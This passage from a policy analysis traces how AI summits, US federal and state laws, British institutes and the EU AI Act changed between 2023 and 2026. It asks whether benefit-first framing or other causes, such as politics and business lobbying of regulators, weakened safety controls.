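Some of the work begun at Bletchley continued regardless of each summit's theme. In 2023 a British minister told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, would lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier models. The report became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio's team published an interim version before the Seoul summit, a full report before Paris and a second before New Delhi. The government institutes that test AI models also kept cooperating, though their network dropped the word "safety" from its name.

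*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits early results such as the report and the Seoul commitments to the summits' format, regular schedule and ability to secure concrete promises. This explanation doesn't rely on the summits' theme. But the concrete safety promises stopped in Paris and New Delhi, where the format was much the same, so a regular schedule was not enough.

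The report survived, but it had limited effect on what leaders agreed. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, complained that the Paris summit should at least have addressed the concerns in that January's report, according to Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*. Like the British academies' report on nanotechnology, the AI report did not bind the governments that received it.

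### Attendance without influence

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives the attendance as 100 at Bletchley, over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi. These figures are not directly comparable, because Bletchley was invitation-only and the Indian summit was open to the public. DGA Group counts 300,000 registered delegates in New Delhi.

Formal participation grew much less. Hickok and colleagues describe it at each summit. Few civil society groups attended Bletchley. France included them in a steering committee and working groups, with variable effect, but restricted access to the main event. India accredited their sessions as part of the official program but excluded them on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives. Alanoca and Okolo add that the New Delhi summit clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of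 Ramadan.

Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist who chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, says that its members were all countries and international organizations, not companies. The group's main product was still a guidance note with no obligations. Companies had no votes with which to weaken the note, but they may have had influence through other channels, such as governments that wanted their investment.

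### The case for the later agenda

Critics had called the Bletchley agenda narrow before the summit began. In October 2023 more than 100 organizations told the prime minister in a letter that a closed event dominated by large technology companies was marginalizing the people whom AI affected most. The signatories included the Trades Union Congress, which had nominated members to Britain's genetic engineering committee in the 1970s. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, credits New Delhi with taking up questions that the earlier, safety-oriented summits had not.

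Ravindran defends the change in a podcast interview, Singh and Ravindran's *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right* (2026). He argues that poorer countries can use AI to extend basic health care and education to people who lack them, so opening the discussion with a tiny chance of human extinction would have been the wrong framing. He estimates that more than 60 percent of the events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. Because that figure includes access, it doesn't measure how much attention safety received. His working group's two main products were the guidance note, which 22 countries endorsed, and the Trusted AI Commons, a planned library of tests and methods for countries that lack their own.

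He has a point about substance. Testing a model in Hindi or Swahili is a safety measure, whatever the organizers call it, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. India also tightened a domestic rule a few days before the summit, announcing on 10 February 2026 that platforms must remove deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) within as little as three hours. DGA Group describes the rule as among the strictest of its kind in the world. India was thus willing to impose a binding control on a harm its voters already knew about, even though it took a benefit-first approach to the summit.

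The later summits, though, widened the agenda mainly by adding benefits. Their texts lack the firmer promises about everyday harms that we would expect if the summits had simply shifted their focus from catastrophic risks to those harms. On jobs, the New Delhi declaration offers voluntary principles on retraining. It doesn't mention human rights, bias or privacy, all of which appear in the supposedly narrow Bletchley text. Hickok and colleagues welcome the focus on access but fault the declaration for failing to address human rights.

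### Which change explains the weaker promises?

Between 2023 and 2026 the hosts, the theme, the American government and the number of signatories all changed. Four summits are too few to separate the effects of these changes statistically, but the order of events rules out some simple explanations.

Rising attendance is the weakest explanation for the diluted summit texts, because the extra visitors had no say over them. The growing number of governments is a more plausible one, because a text that 90 countries must accept will tend toward what the most reluctant will sign. Ravindran says that almost none of the 22 countries would have supported the guidance note if it had been prescriptive. But a small group does not guarantee firm promises, since only ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul leaders' declaration, and it was not binding.

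The summits' theme changed before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, so his return can't explain the change. The Seoul summit put innovation and inclusivity beside safety in May 2024, and France chose the name "AI Action Summit" before Americans voted that November. Trump's government did limit what later summits could agree. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and said that growth should come before safety. An unnamed official told the *Financial Times* that the Paris statement's language on international governance had put the US government off.

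Britain publicly gave nearly the opposite reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement, that it did too little. A spokesperson for the prime minister said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

A year later, the United States signed the summit declaration in New Delhi. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the AFP news agency that the American signature showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

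The drafting history is consistent with both American pressure and Indian preference. DGA Group reports that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons", and that outside pressure appears to have softened some provisions, though it doesn't identify who objected. A revised draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already had the new name and lacked the words "risk" and "safety", so these changes came before the leaders arrived. Since Ravindran says that India deliberately avoided leading with danger, the hosts might have written a similar text without American pressure.

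A summit's theme is almost impossible to separate from its host, because the host picks the theme. The clearest loss was the absence of red lines at the French summit. France had decided in 2024 to concentrate on something else, which is some evidence that framing had an effect. But the United States would probably have blocked international thresholds even if France had kept them on the agenda. The strongest evidence against a simple framing effect is that companies made their most detailed safety promises in Seoul, under a mixed theme, and not at Bletchley. A theme that adds innovation to safety can evidently coexist with new controls if the organizers still have safety work to finish.

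### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 French president Emmanuel Macron returned to the theme of safety. He brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and spoke of real risks to collective security. AI had become more capable since his first summit, and Ravindran said that June that frontier risks had changed in ways that would have seemed speculative a year earlier. This is only a partial test of the host's role, because the theme changed under the same host but the evidence about the hazard changed too.

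The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories: six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four civil society organizations. The statement remained open for signature. The next day, the Dutch government published a version titled *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI. The United States took part in the discussion but did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

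The text mentions risk twelve times, and some of its promises go further than those made in Seoul. Developers commit to disclosing known risks and to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories commit to sharing information about serious incidents. The opening paragraphs still describe AI as an unprecedented driver of progress and give "safe adoption" as the aim.

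Under the Paris Call, outside evaluation applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no common limit on the risk a model may pose. CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, said the call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). A return to harm-first language by a small group of willing signatories did not by itself produce firm controls.

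It also did not bring in the absent companies, though Google signed another voluntary document within weeks. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed in early December to ten "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

The Paris Call also has no deadlines. The Seoul commitments had one, and several companies published their frameworks only as it arrived.

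## AI rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union

The summits left binding rules to national governments and the European Union. In early 2025 the United States, Britain and the EU all began to present AI more as an economic opportunity. Each already had safety rules or testing programs, so we can compare the controls before and after this change. Several American states then passed laws on the most capable models while the federal government was trying to stop the states from doing so.

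### Washington's change of frame

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development of AI. It also covered growth and hiring, but its strongest control concerned danger. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time, had to tell the Department of Commerce about its plans, its protections against theft of the model and its safety test results, but the government had no power to stop a release.

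President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The duty to report test results ended because the Commerce Department had proposed but never finished a regulation to make it routine.

When a benefit-first order replaced Biden's harm-first one, the binding reporting duty ended, as the framing claim predicts. But the Republican platform had promised before the election to repeal Biden's order, so the same party chose both the new framing and the repeal. After the election, the duty would have ended even if the new order had opened with a paragraph about danger.

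The administration's action plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", contained more than 90 proposals. It told agencies to remove rules that slowed AI and to consider a state's AI laws when giving out money. It also proposed testing the most capable models for national security risks and requiring federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The benefit-first frame allowed controls on weapons and espionage but not on bias or misinformation.

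The government then added a safety measure without changing its general message. An order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a sharp change of direction. The request is voluntary, and officials cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Biden's order was compulsory but required only a report, which would reveal much less than the model itself, which Trump's order requests.

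The president and his party were the same as in 2025, so neither explains the change, but the evidence had changed. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break through a simulated company network that Britain's AI Security Institute uses for testing. The June order was largely about cybersecurity, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Public opinion may also have mattered. In a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,330 adults, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The government hasn't done enough to regulate AI, most Americans say*, nearly two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and fewer than two in ten expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade.

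The benefit-first frame may still have kept the measure voluntary. The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public therefore could not check what companies had agreed to. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

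### Two memos on the government's own use of AI

The rules for federal agencies' own AI systems allow a closer comparison. Laws passed in 2020 and 2022 require the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue guidance on these systems, so the new administration had to replace the Biden guidance rather than just cancel it. The Biden version, M-24-10, came out in March 2024, and the Trump version, M-25-21, came out in April 2025.

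The titles of OMB's two memos show the change of frame. The 2024 memo is *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and the 2025 memo is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new title puts innovation first and replaces "risk management" with "public trust". The new memo tells agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" and to cut bureaucratic restrictions, but the safeguards changed much less than this language suggests.

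| Safeguard | 2024 memo | 2025 memo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI | Renamed and merged |
| Uses presumed to be covered | Includes elections and many uses in education | Leaves those out | Narrowed |
| Systems that break the rules | Agency must stop using them | Same | Kept |
| Testing before use | Must show that the system works in real conditions | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes | Kept, with less detail |
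| Impact assessment | No use unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Record benefits, costs and impacts; an official signs to accept the risk | Kept, without the benefit test |
| Review by someone outside the development team | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Monitoring | Human review at least once a year | Periodic human review "where feasible" | Loosened |
| Staff training and human oversight | Yes | Yes | Kept |
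| Bias | Find and reduce harmful disparities, even lawful ones | Look for possible violations of civil rights law | Narrowed |
| Consultation | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate | Loosened |
| Human review of appeals | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate | Kept |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Yes | No | Dropped |
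| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Yes, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible | Mostly dropped |
| Small pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if the agency's AI chief certifies them | Loosened |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 | 16 months later |

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, find the continuity between the memos more striking than the changes. The second memo is about a third shorter, but they point out that some cuts may only remove passages made redundant by merging two categories. The loss of notice and opt-out is a clearer change. If an algorithm rejects someone's benefits claim, she may still be able to appeal, but the memo no longer requires the agency to tell her that an algorithm was involved. The second memo also drops the words "equity" and "bias" completely. Friedler worked on the Biden memo,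 so she has a reason to stress its lasting influence, but the two texts support her reading.

The removal of bias checks probably had little to do with putting benefits first. The administration opposed equity programs across the government, and in April 2025 the president ordered agencies to stop treating a practice as discriminatory just because it harms one group more than another. The administration would have removed the bias checks from a harm-first memo too. Dropping the notice and opt-out requirements and exempting pilots fits the benefit-first frame better, because such requirements slow the introduction of new systems.

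Existing law and staff helped the other safeguards survive. The 2020 and 2022 statutes mention civil rights and privacy, and the 2022 act tied OMB's guidance to principles that Trump had signed in 2020. Friedler and Selbst add that two senior White House technology advisers, Lynne Parker and Michael Kratsios, had worked on AI policy in Trump's first term. Parker had also worked under Biden. The agencies' AI chiefs stayed as well. At least 57 agencies had appointed one by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

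Some of the public's earlier suggestions lasted too. OMB received 208 written comments on its 2023 draft, and OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) describes how it handled them. Commenters worried that AI chiefs could waive the safeguards too easily, so OMB required the chiefs to recertify each waiver every year and publish a summary of it. The Trump memo kept both requirements. In March 2025 a coalition led by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties organization, asked the new administration to keep all the safeguards, with partial success.

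The rules' main weakness is enforcement. In 2024, OMB refused to make agencies' budgets depend on compliance. When the new deadline passed in April 2026, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported on what 28 agencies had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for 90 systems and stopped using four others. The Department of Energy had relabeled two systems, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact, which exempted them from the rules. The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no update. Homeland Security's law enforcement operations use Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app that is one of the most controversial systems the rules cover.

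We can't tell whether the new frame caused these gaps, because nobody knows how well agencies would have complied under Biden's memo. The government replaced the memo four months after its deadline, and agencies could request extensions of up to a year.

### The renamed institutes

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. Both governments renamed theirs in 2025.

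Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech and would focus on serious threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry. These changes altered which harms it covered, but they weren't a move to benefit-first framing, because "security" is as much a harm word as "safety". They did come a month after ministers published a plan about AI's economic opportunities, though.

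The institute did not reduce its testing. It lists annual funding of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, and its first report on trends in frontier AI, in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. It still publishes results that companies might find uncomfortable. On 1 December 2026 it reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network.

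Britain's institute has expertise and money but no legal power over model releases. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but no bill appeared in 2025. Its growth-first message may have contributed to the delay. Trade is at least as plausible a cause. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, at a time when Britain was trying to avoid American tariffs.

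The American institute took a benefit-first name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The center's new tasks included guarding against what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Like its predecessor, it has the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and relies on voluntary agreements with companies.

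The center was already small before it was renamed. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, a fraction of its British counterpart's budget. In May 2026 it added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those with OpenAI and Anthropic, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. In late 2024 it published detailed tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but its main public reports in the months after the renaming covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot. This change fits the government's description of AI as a race with China, though the secrecy of national security work could also explain it.

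### The European Union: benefits, then a strict law, then delay

The EU began with a benefit-first strategy and then passed a stricter AI law than the United States or Britain, which doesn't fit a simple version of the framing claim. The European Commission's 2018 strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, put technological and industrial capacity first, then preparing workers for change, then ethics and law. That year the Commission also appointed 52 experts to write ethical guidelines.

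Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, described its argument over "red lines" in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He had helped draft a list of uses that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He wrote that industry representatives and others who wanted a "positive vision" insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". This is the account of one participant on the losing side, but the wording did change, and the published guidelines used "critical concerns" instead.

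However, some of the red lines later became law. In 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would ban social scoring by public authorities. The final version, in force since August 2024, bans it for companies too. The Act doesn't cover military uses, so it leaves out Metzinger's point about weapons. The guidelines had been voluntary, but the Commission that wrote the Act took office after the 2019 European elections with a promise to legislate. The Parliament also had a vote on the Act, but not on the guidelines.

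The EU's AI Act sorts AI by risk. A company that breaks one of its bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a "simplification" package, arguing that this would help European companies compete. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments agreed on a text in May 2026.

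| Tier | Examples | Main duties | Original start | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Social scoring; collecting face images in bulk from the internet | Do not sell or use | February 2025 | Unchanged, plus a new ban on apps that make sexual images of people without consent |
| High-risk, stand-alone | Software for hiring, credit or policing | Risk management, good data, human oversight and an assessment before sale | August 2026 | December 2027 |
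| High-risk, inside regulated products | Medical devices, lifts | The same | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, generated images | Tell people that they are dealing with AI; mark generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for marking content from systems already on sale |
| General-purpose models | The models behind chatbots | Documentation; the most capable must also test for and reduce severe risks | August 2025 | Unchanged |
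| Minimal | Spam filters | None | None | None |

The biggest loss was a 16-month delay in the high-risk tier's protections for people whom software rejects for a job or a loan. The agreement also takes machinery out of the Act's direct scope and leaves its AI hazards to the EU's machinery law. Smaller companies that had outgrown the existing relief for small firms get simpler paperwork.

The negotiators rejected some of the Commission's proposed cuts. The Commission had wanted to excuse companies from registering a system in a high-risk field if they had themselves judged it not to be high-risk. The agreed text keeps the registration requirement, so regulators can see which companies have exempted themselves. The Commission had also wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the completion of technical standards, but the negotiators set fixed dates instead.

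The amendment is the best European evidence for the framing claim, since the EU began to stress competitiveness and then postponed its most extensive duties. But several other causes pointed the same way:

- The bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines. Companies would have had to comply without an agreed way of showing that they did.
- More than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause.
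- Trump had threatened tariffs that August against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American firms.
- The 2024 elections had moved the Parliament to the right.

Late standards explain the pattern of delays somewhat better than American pressure or a general enthusiasm for growth does. The high-risk duties depend on those standards and had the longest delay. The duties on general-purpose models rely on a code of practice that was ready in July 2025, and they kept their date even though American companies disliked them most. Late standards can't explain the changes for machinery or smaller companies, which seem to come from the competitiveness agenda and the industries behind it.

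Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had it produce sexualized images of real women and children. In response, the EU added the new ban to a package meant to reduce regulation. As with India's deepfake rule, a harm that voters could see led to a new restriction even though official policy emphasized other goals.

### California's two bills

California's legislature passed two bills on the most capable AI models, both by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025.

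| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
| Whom it covers | Developers of models that use more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train | Developers above the same computing threshold, with the fullest duties for those earning over $500 million a year |
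| Before training | A safety plan and the ability to shut the model down | Nothing |
| Before release | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
| Outside check | Independent audit every year | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | For harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the model's computing cost, and 30% for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |
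| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 made several of the companies' voluntary Seoul promises legally enforceable in California, but it is much weaker than its predecessor, SB 1047. That bill would have made it illegal for a company to release a model that it should have known was too dangerous, while SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety plan and follow it.

The two bills differ less in framing than in the duties they impose. The findings in both begin with California's world leadership in AI, then cover the technology's benefits and then its risks. Both bills address catastrophic risks. SB 53 replaces "safe and secure" in the title with "transparency" and adds that rules should balance benefits against risks. Such a small change in wording seems unlikely to explain why SB 53 dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the release ban.

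Newsom opened his veto message by noting California's lead in the industry, with 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, so it would not cover a small model making medical decisions. He also asked for rules based on evidence. OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms and several members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had urged him or the legislature to reject the bill. The governor therefore faced benefit-first framing and heavy lobbying at the same time. Framing may matter most when someone with veto power adopts it.

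Consultation also changed when Newsom asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, to lead a working group. Their June 2025 report recommended public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it. Although the working group had favored outside checks, he dropped a requirement for independent audits shortly before the final vote, probably because of the threat of a second veto. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, then endorsed SB 53.

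### New York, Illinois and party control

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version, like SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the release ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

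Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California had dropped an audit requirement twice, most recently within the previous year.

All three laws passed while the federal government put benefits first and opposed them. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states, and this is probably the most important rival explanation for the laws. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, including more than 1,700 individual votes in 32 roll calls. States under Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI policies. Liberal and Democratic legislators were also more likely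 to vote for consumer protection bills, while votes on economic development bills showed no clear partisan pattern.

States were also less likely to adopt AI policies when unemployment or inflation was rising. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators feared looking inattentive to jobs. If so, economic worry can hold back AI laws whether they are framed around benefits or harms. The data end in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether the same is true of the frontier AI laws.

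### The federal attempt to block state laws

Benefit-first governments can also weaken controls by stopping others from regulating. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this provision by 99 votes to 1, with nearly all Republican senators rejecting a measure that their party's president supported.

In December 2025 Trump tried to block state AI laws without Congress. His order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the laws stayed in force unless a court or Congress acted. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, about a week later. By June 2026 states were regulating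 AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

According to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, the White House then began negotiating to block state AI laws in return for federal laws on children's online safety, unauthorized digital replicas of people and age verification. Public demand for protection was strong enough that even an administration that wanted fewer rules had to offer some.

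A bipartisan draft bill in the House proposed a different exchange that month. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, but it would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), which is more often than Illinois requires. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026), making them harder for a later president to cancel. Unions and consumer groups opposed the freeze, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced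 AI.

Congress had passed no general AI law by the end of 2026. Dozens of bills were pending in September, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The federal government's main controls on frontier models were still voluntary, and the binding controls came from the states.

Democrats made gains in the November midterm elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Any such changes would follow both an election and a year of alarming results from hacking tests, so it would be hard to attribute them to a change in framing.

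## Who took part, and how much that explains

California's two AI bills described the technology in nearly the same way, but the second followed the advice of a new group of academics and imposed much lighter duties. Rules may therefore depend more on who helps write them than on how a government describes a technology. Much of the research on who influences rules concerns the American practice of inviting comments on drafts, which leaves a written record of what each commenter asked for.

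### Business and public comments on draft rules

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency usually has to publish a draft rule, invite comments from anyone and respond to the substantive ones before it issues the final rule. Researchers can then compare the draft, the comments and the final rule.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001, on subjects such as labor and transport. Coders judged whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation and which way the final rule moved. Business requests influenced the final rules, but requests from other groups did not. Business influence also grew with its share of the comments. Firms can evidently influence rules even when agencies have a duty to protect workers or travelers, as labor and transport agencies do.

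When an agency makes a change that a letter requested, that doesn't prove the letter influenced it, because the agency might have made the change anyway. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comments that Count*, looked for stronger evidence in the footnotes of final rules, where the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cites letters when it explains a change. They studied more than 6,600 letters about 25 rules on how companies are run, all finalized between 2007 and 2023. About 96 percent of public companies' letters favored giving managers more freedom, compared with 29 percent of academics' letters and 8 percent of individuals' letters.

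Du and colleagues counted the changes that were in line with a letter and subtracted those that went against it. By that measure, a company's letter scored 0.35 changes higher than an academic's, or about one extra change for every three letters, though several letters can be credited with the same change. The gap remained after they allowed for the length and sophistication of the letters. They suspect that regulators pay more attention to people who can afford to sue them.

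Share prices suggest that the changes served managers at shareholders' expense. When the SEC cited a company's letter in support of a change that favored managers, the company's shares fell by about 0.7 percent relative to the market over three days. Shares of companies whose letters did not get such a change rose by about the same amount. If companies won because they knew more about the likely effects of a rule, investors should have welcomed the changes.

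Firms may have even more influence before the public sees a draft. *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Chuck Downing, Gabriel Pündrich and Gabriel Voelcker, describes a larger study that used a language model to sort more than 65,000 letters on 417 SEC proposals from 1995 to 2024. The drafts already agreed with 64 percent of firms' positions and 39 percent of small investors' positions. After adjusting for the question at issue, firms were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average letter writer to agree with a draft, but only 1.2 points more likely to agree with the provisions the SEC later adopted.

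Small investors' views matched the outcome mainly when the SEC dropped a provision, so these investors seem better able to block a rule than to shape one. A study that only compares the draft and final rules would miss the firms' early advantage.

The White House also reviews many rules. Haeder and Yackee's *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015) covers more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. In an earlier count by an advocacy group, reported in the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, 65 percent of the people at the review meetings represented regulated industries and 12 percent represented public interest groups.

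Carpenter and his colleagues (2022) collected more than 260,000 comments on the rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, and found that wealthier organizations were more likely to take part.

None of this shows how much weaker the rules are as a result. Scheffler, in *Failure to Capture*, argues that the research gives little guidance on how much influence business has. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, add that every rule favors somebody, so a rule that suits an industry does not show that the industry controls the regulator. In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted this decision, though historians later took it as a favor to existing stations.

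Moss and Carpenter also distinguish influence that makes a rule less useful from influence that makes it worse than no rule. If a safety rule brings $100 million in benefits and costs $60 million, and lobbying reduces the benefits by $25 million, the rule still has a net benefit of $15 million. They suspect most cases are of this milder kind.

### Mass comment campaigns

Public interest groups often respond to business lobbying by asking their members to send in large numbers of identical comments. In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues examined 1,049 such campaigns on 22 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed from 2012 and finished by January 2017, and compared the campaigns with 417 comments that companies and organizations wrote themselves.

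Their coding resembles the measure of strictness used for the other controls here. For each rule, coders recorded whether the final version covered more or fewer firms, covered more or fewer activities, set tighter or looser limits, moved the deadlines, and required more or less monitoring. On average, the final rules changed as requested on 42 percent of these points for organizations' own comments and 26 percent for campaigns. In its written responses, the EPA mentioned an organization's comment 14 times on average and a campaign three times.

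Groups that wanted strict rules ran 68 percent of the campaigns, while regulated firms and their associations sent 81 percent of the other comments. When Balla and colleagues allowed for this and other differences, the gap between the two kinds of comment was no longer statistically significant. Requests from groups that wanted strict rules still matched the results less often than requests from regulated firms, even under President Obama, whose officials were more likely to share environmentalists' aims.

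The chapter *Policy Influence* objects to comparing form letters with lawyers' letters, since the same organization may send both. It groups commenters into 256 coalitions, some with only one member, and uses assistants' judgments of whether each got what it wanted. The sample included 31 rules with a mass campaign and 45 without, from 36 agencies. Campaigns did little to raise a coalition's success, perhaps partly because groups campaign on rules they expect to lose. Coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them, but those members sided disproportionately with business.

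### Who sits on advisory committees

Committees of outside experts are a cleaner test than comments, because their members hear the same evidence and vote on the same question. Any difference in their votes must come from the members themselves.

Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of the US Food and Drug Administration's drug advisory committees in a 2006 paper in the medical journal JAMA. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant had declared a financial conflict of interest. Excluding the votes of people with conflicts would have made the tallies less favorable to the drugs under review, but would not have changed any majority.

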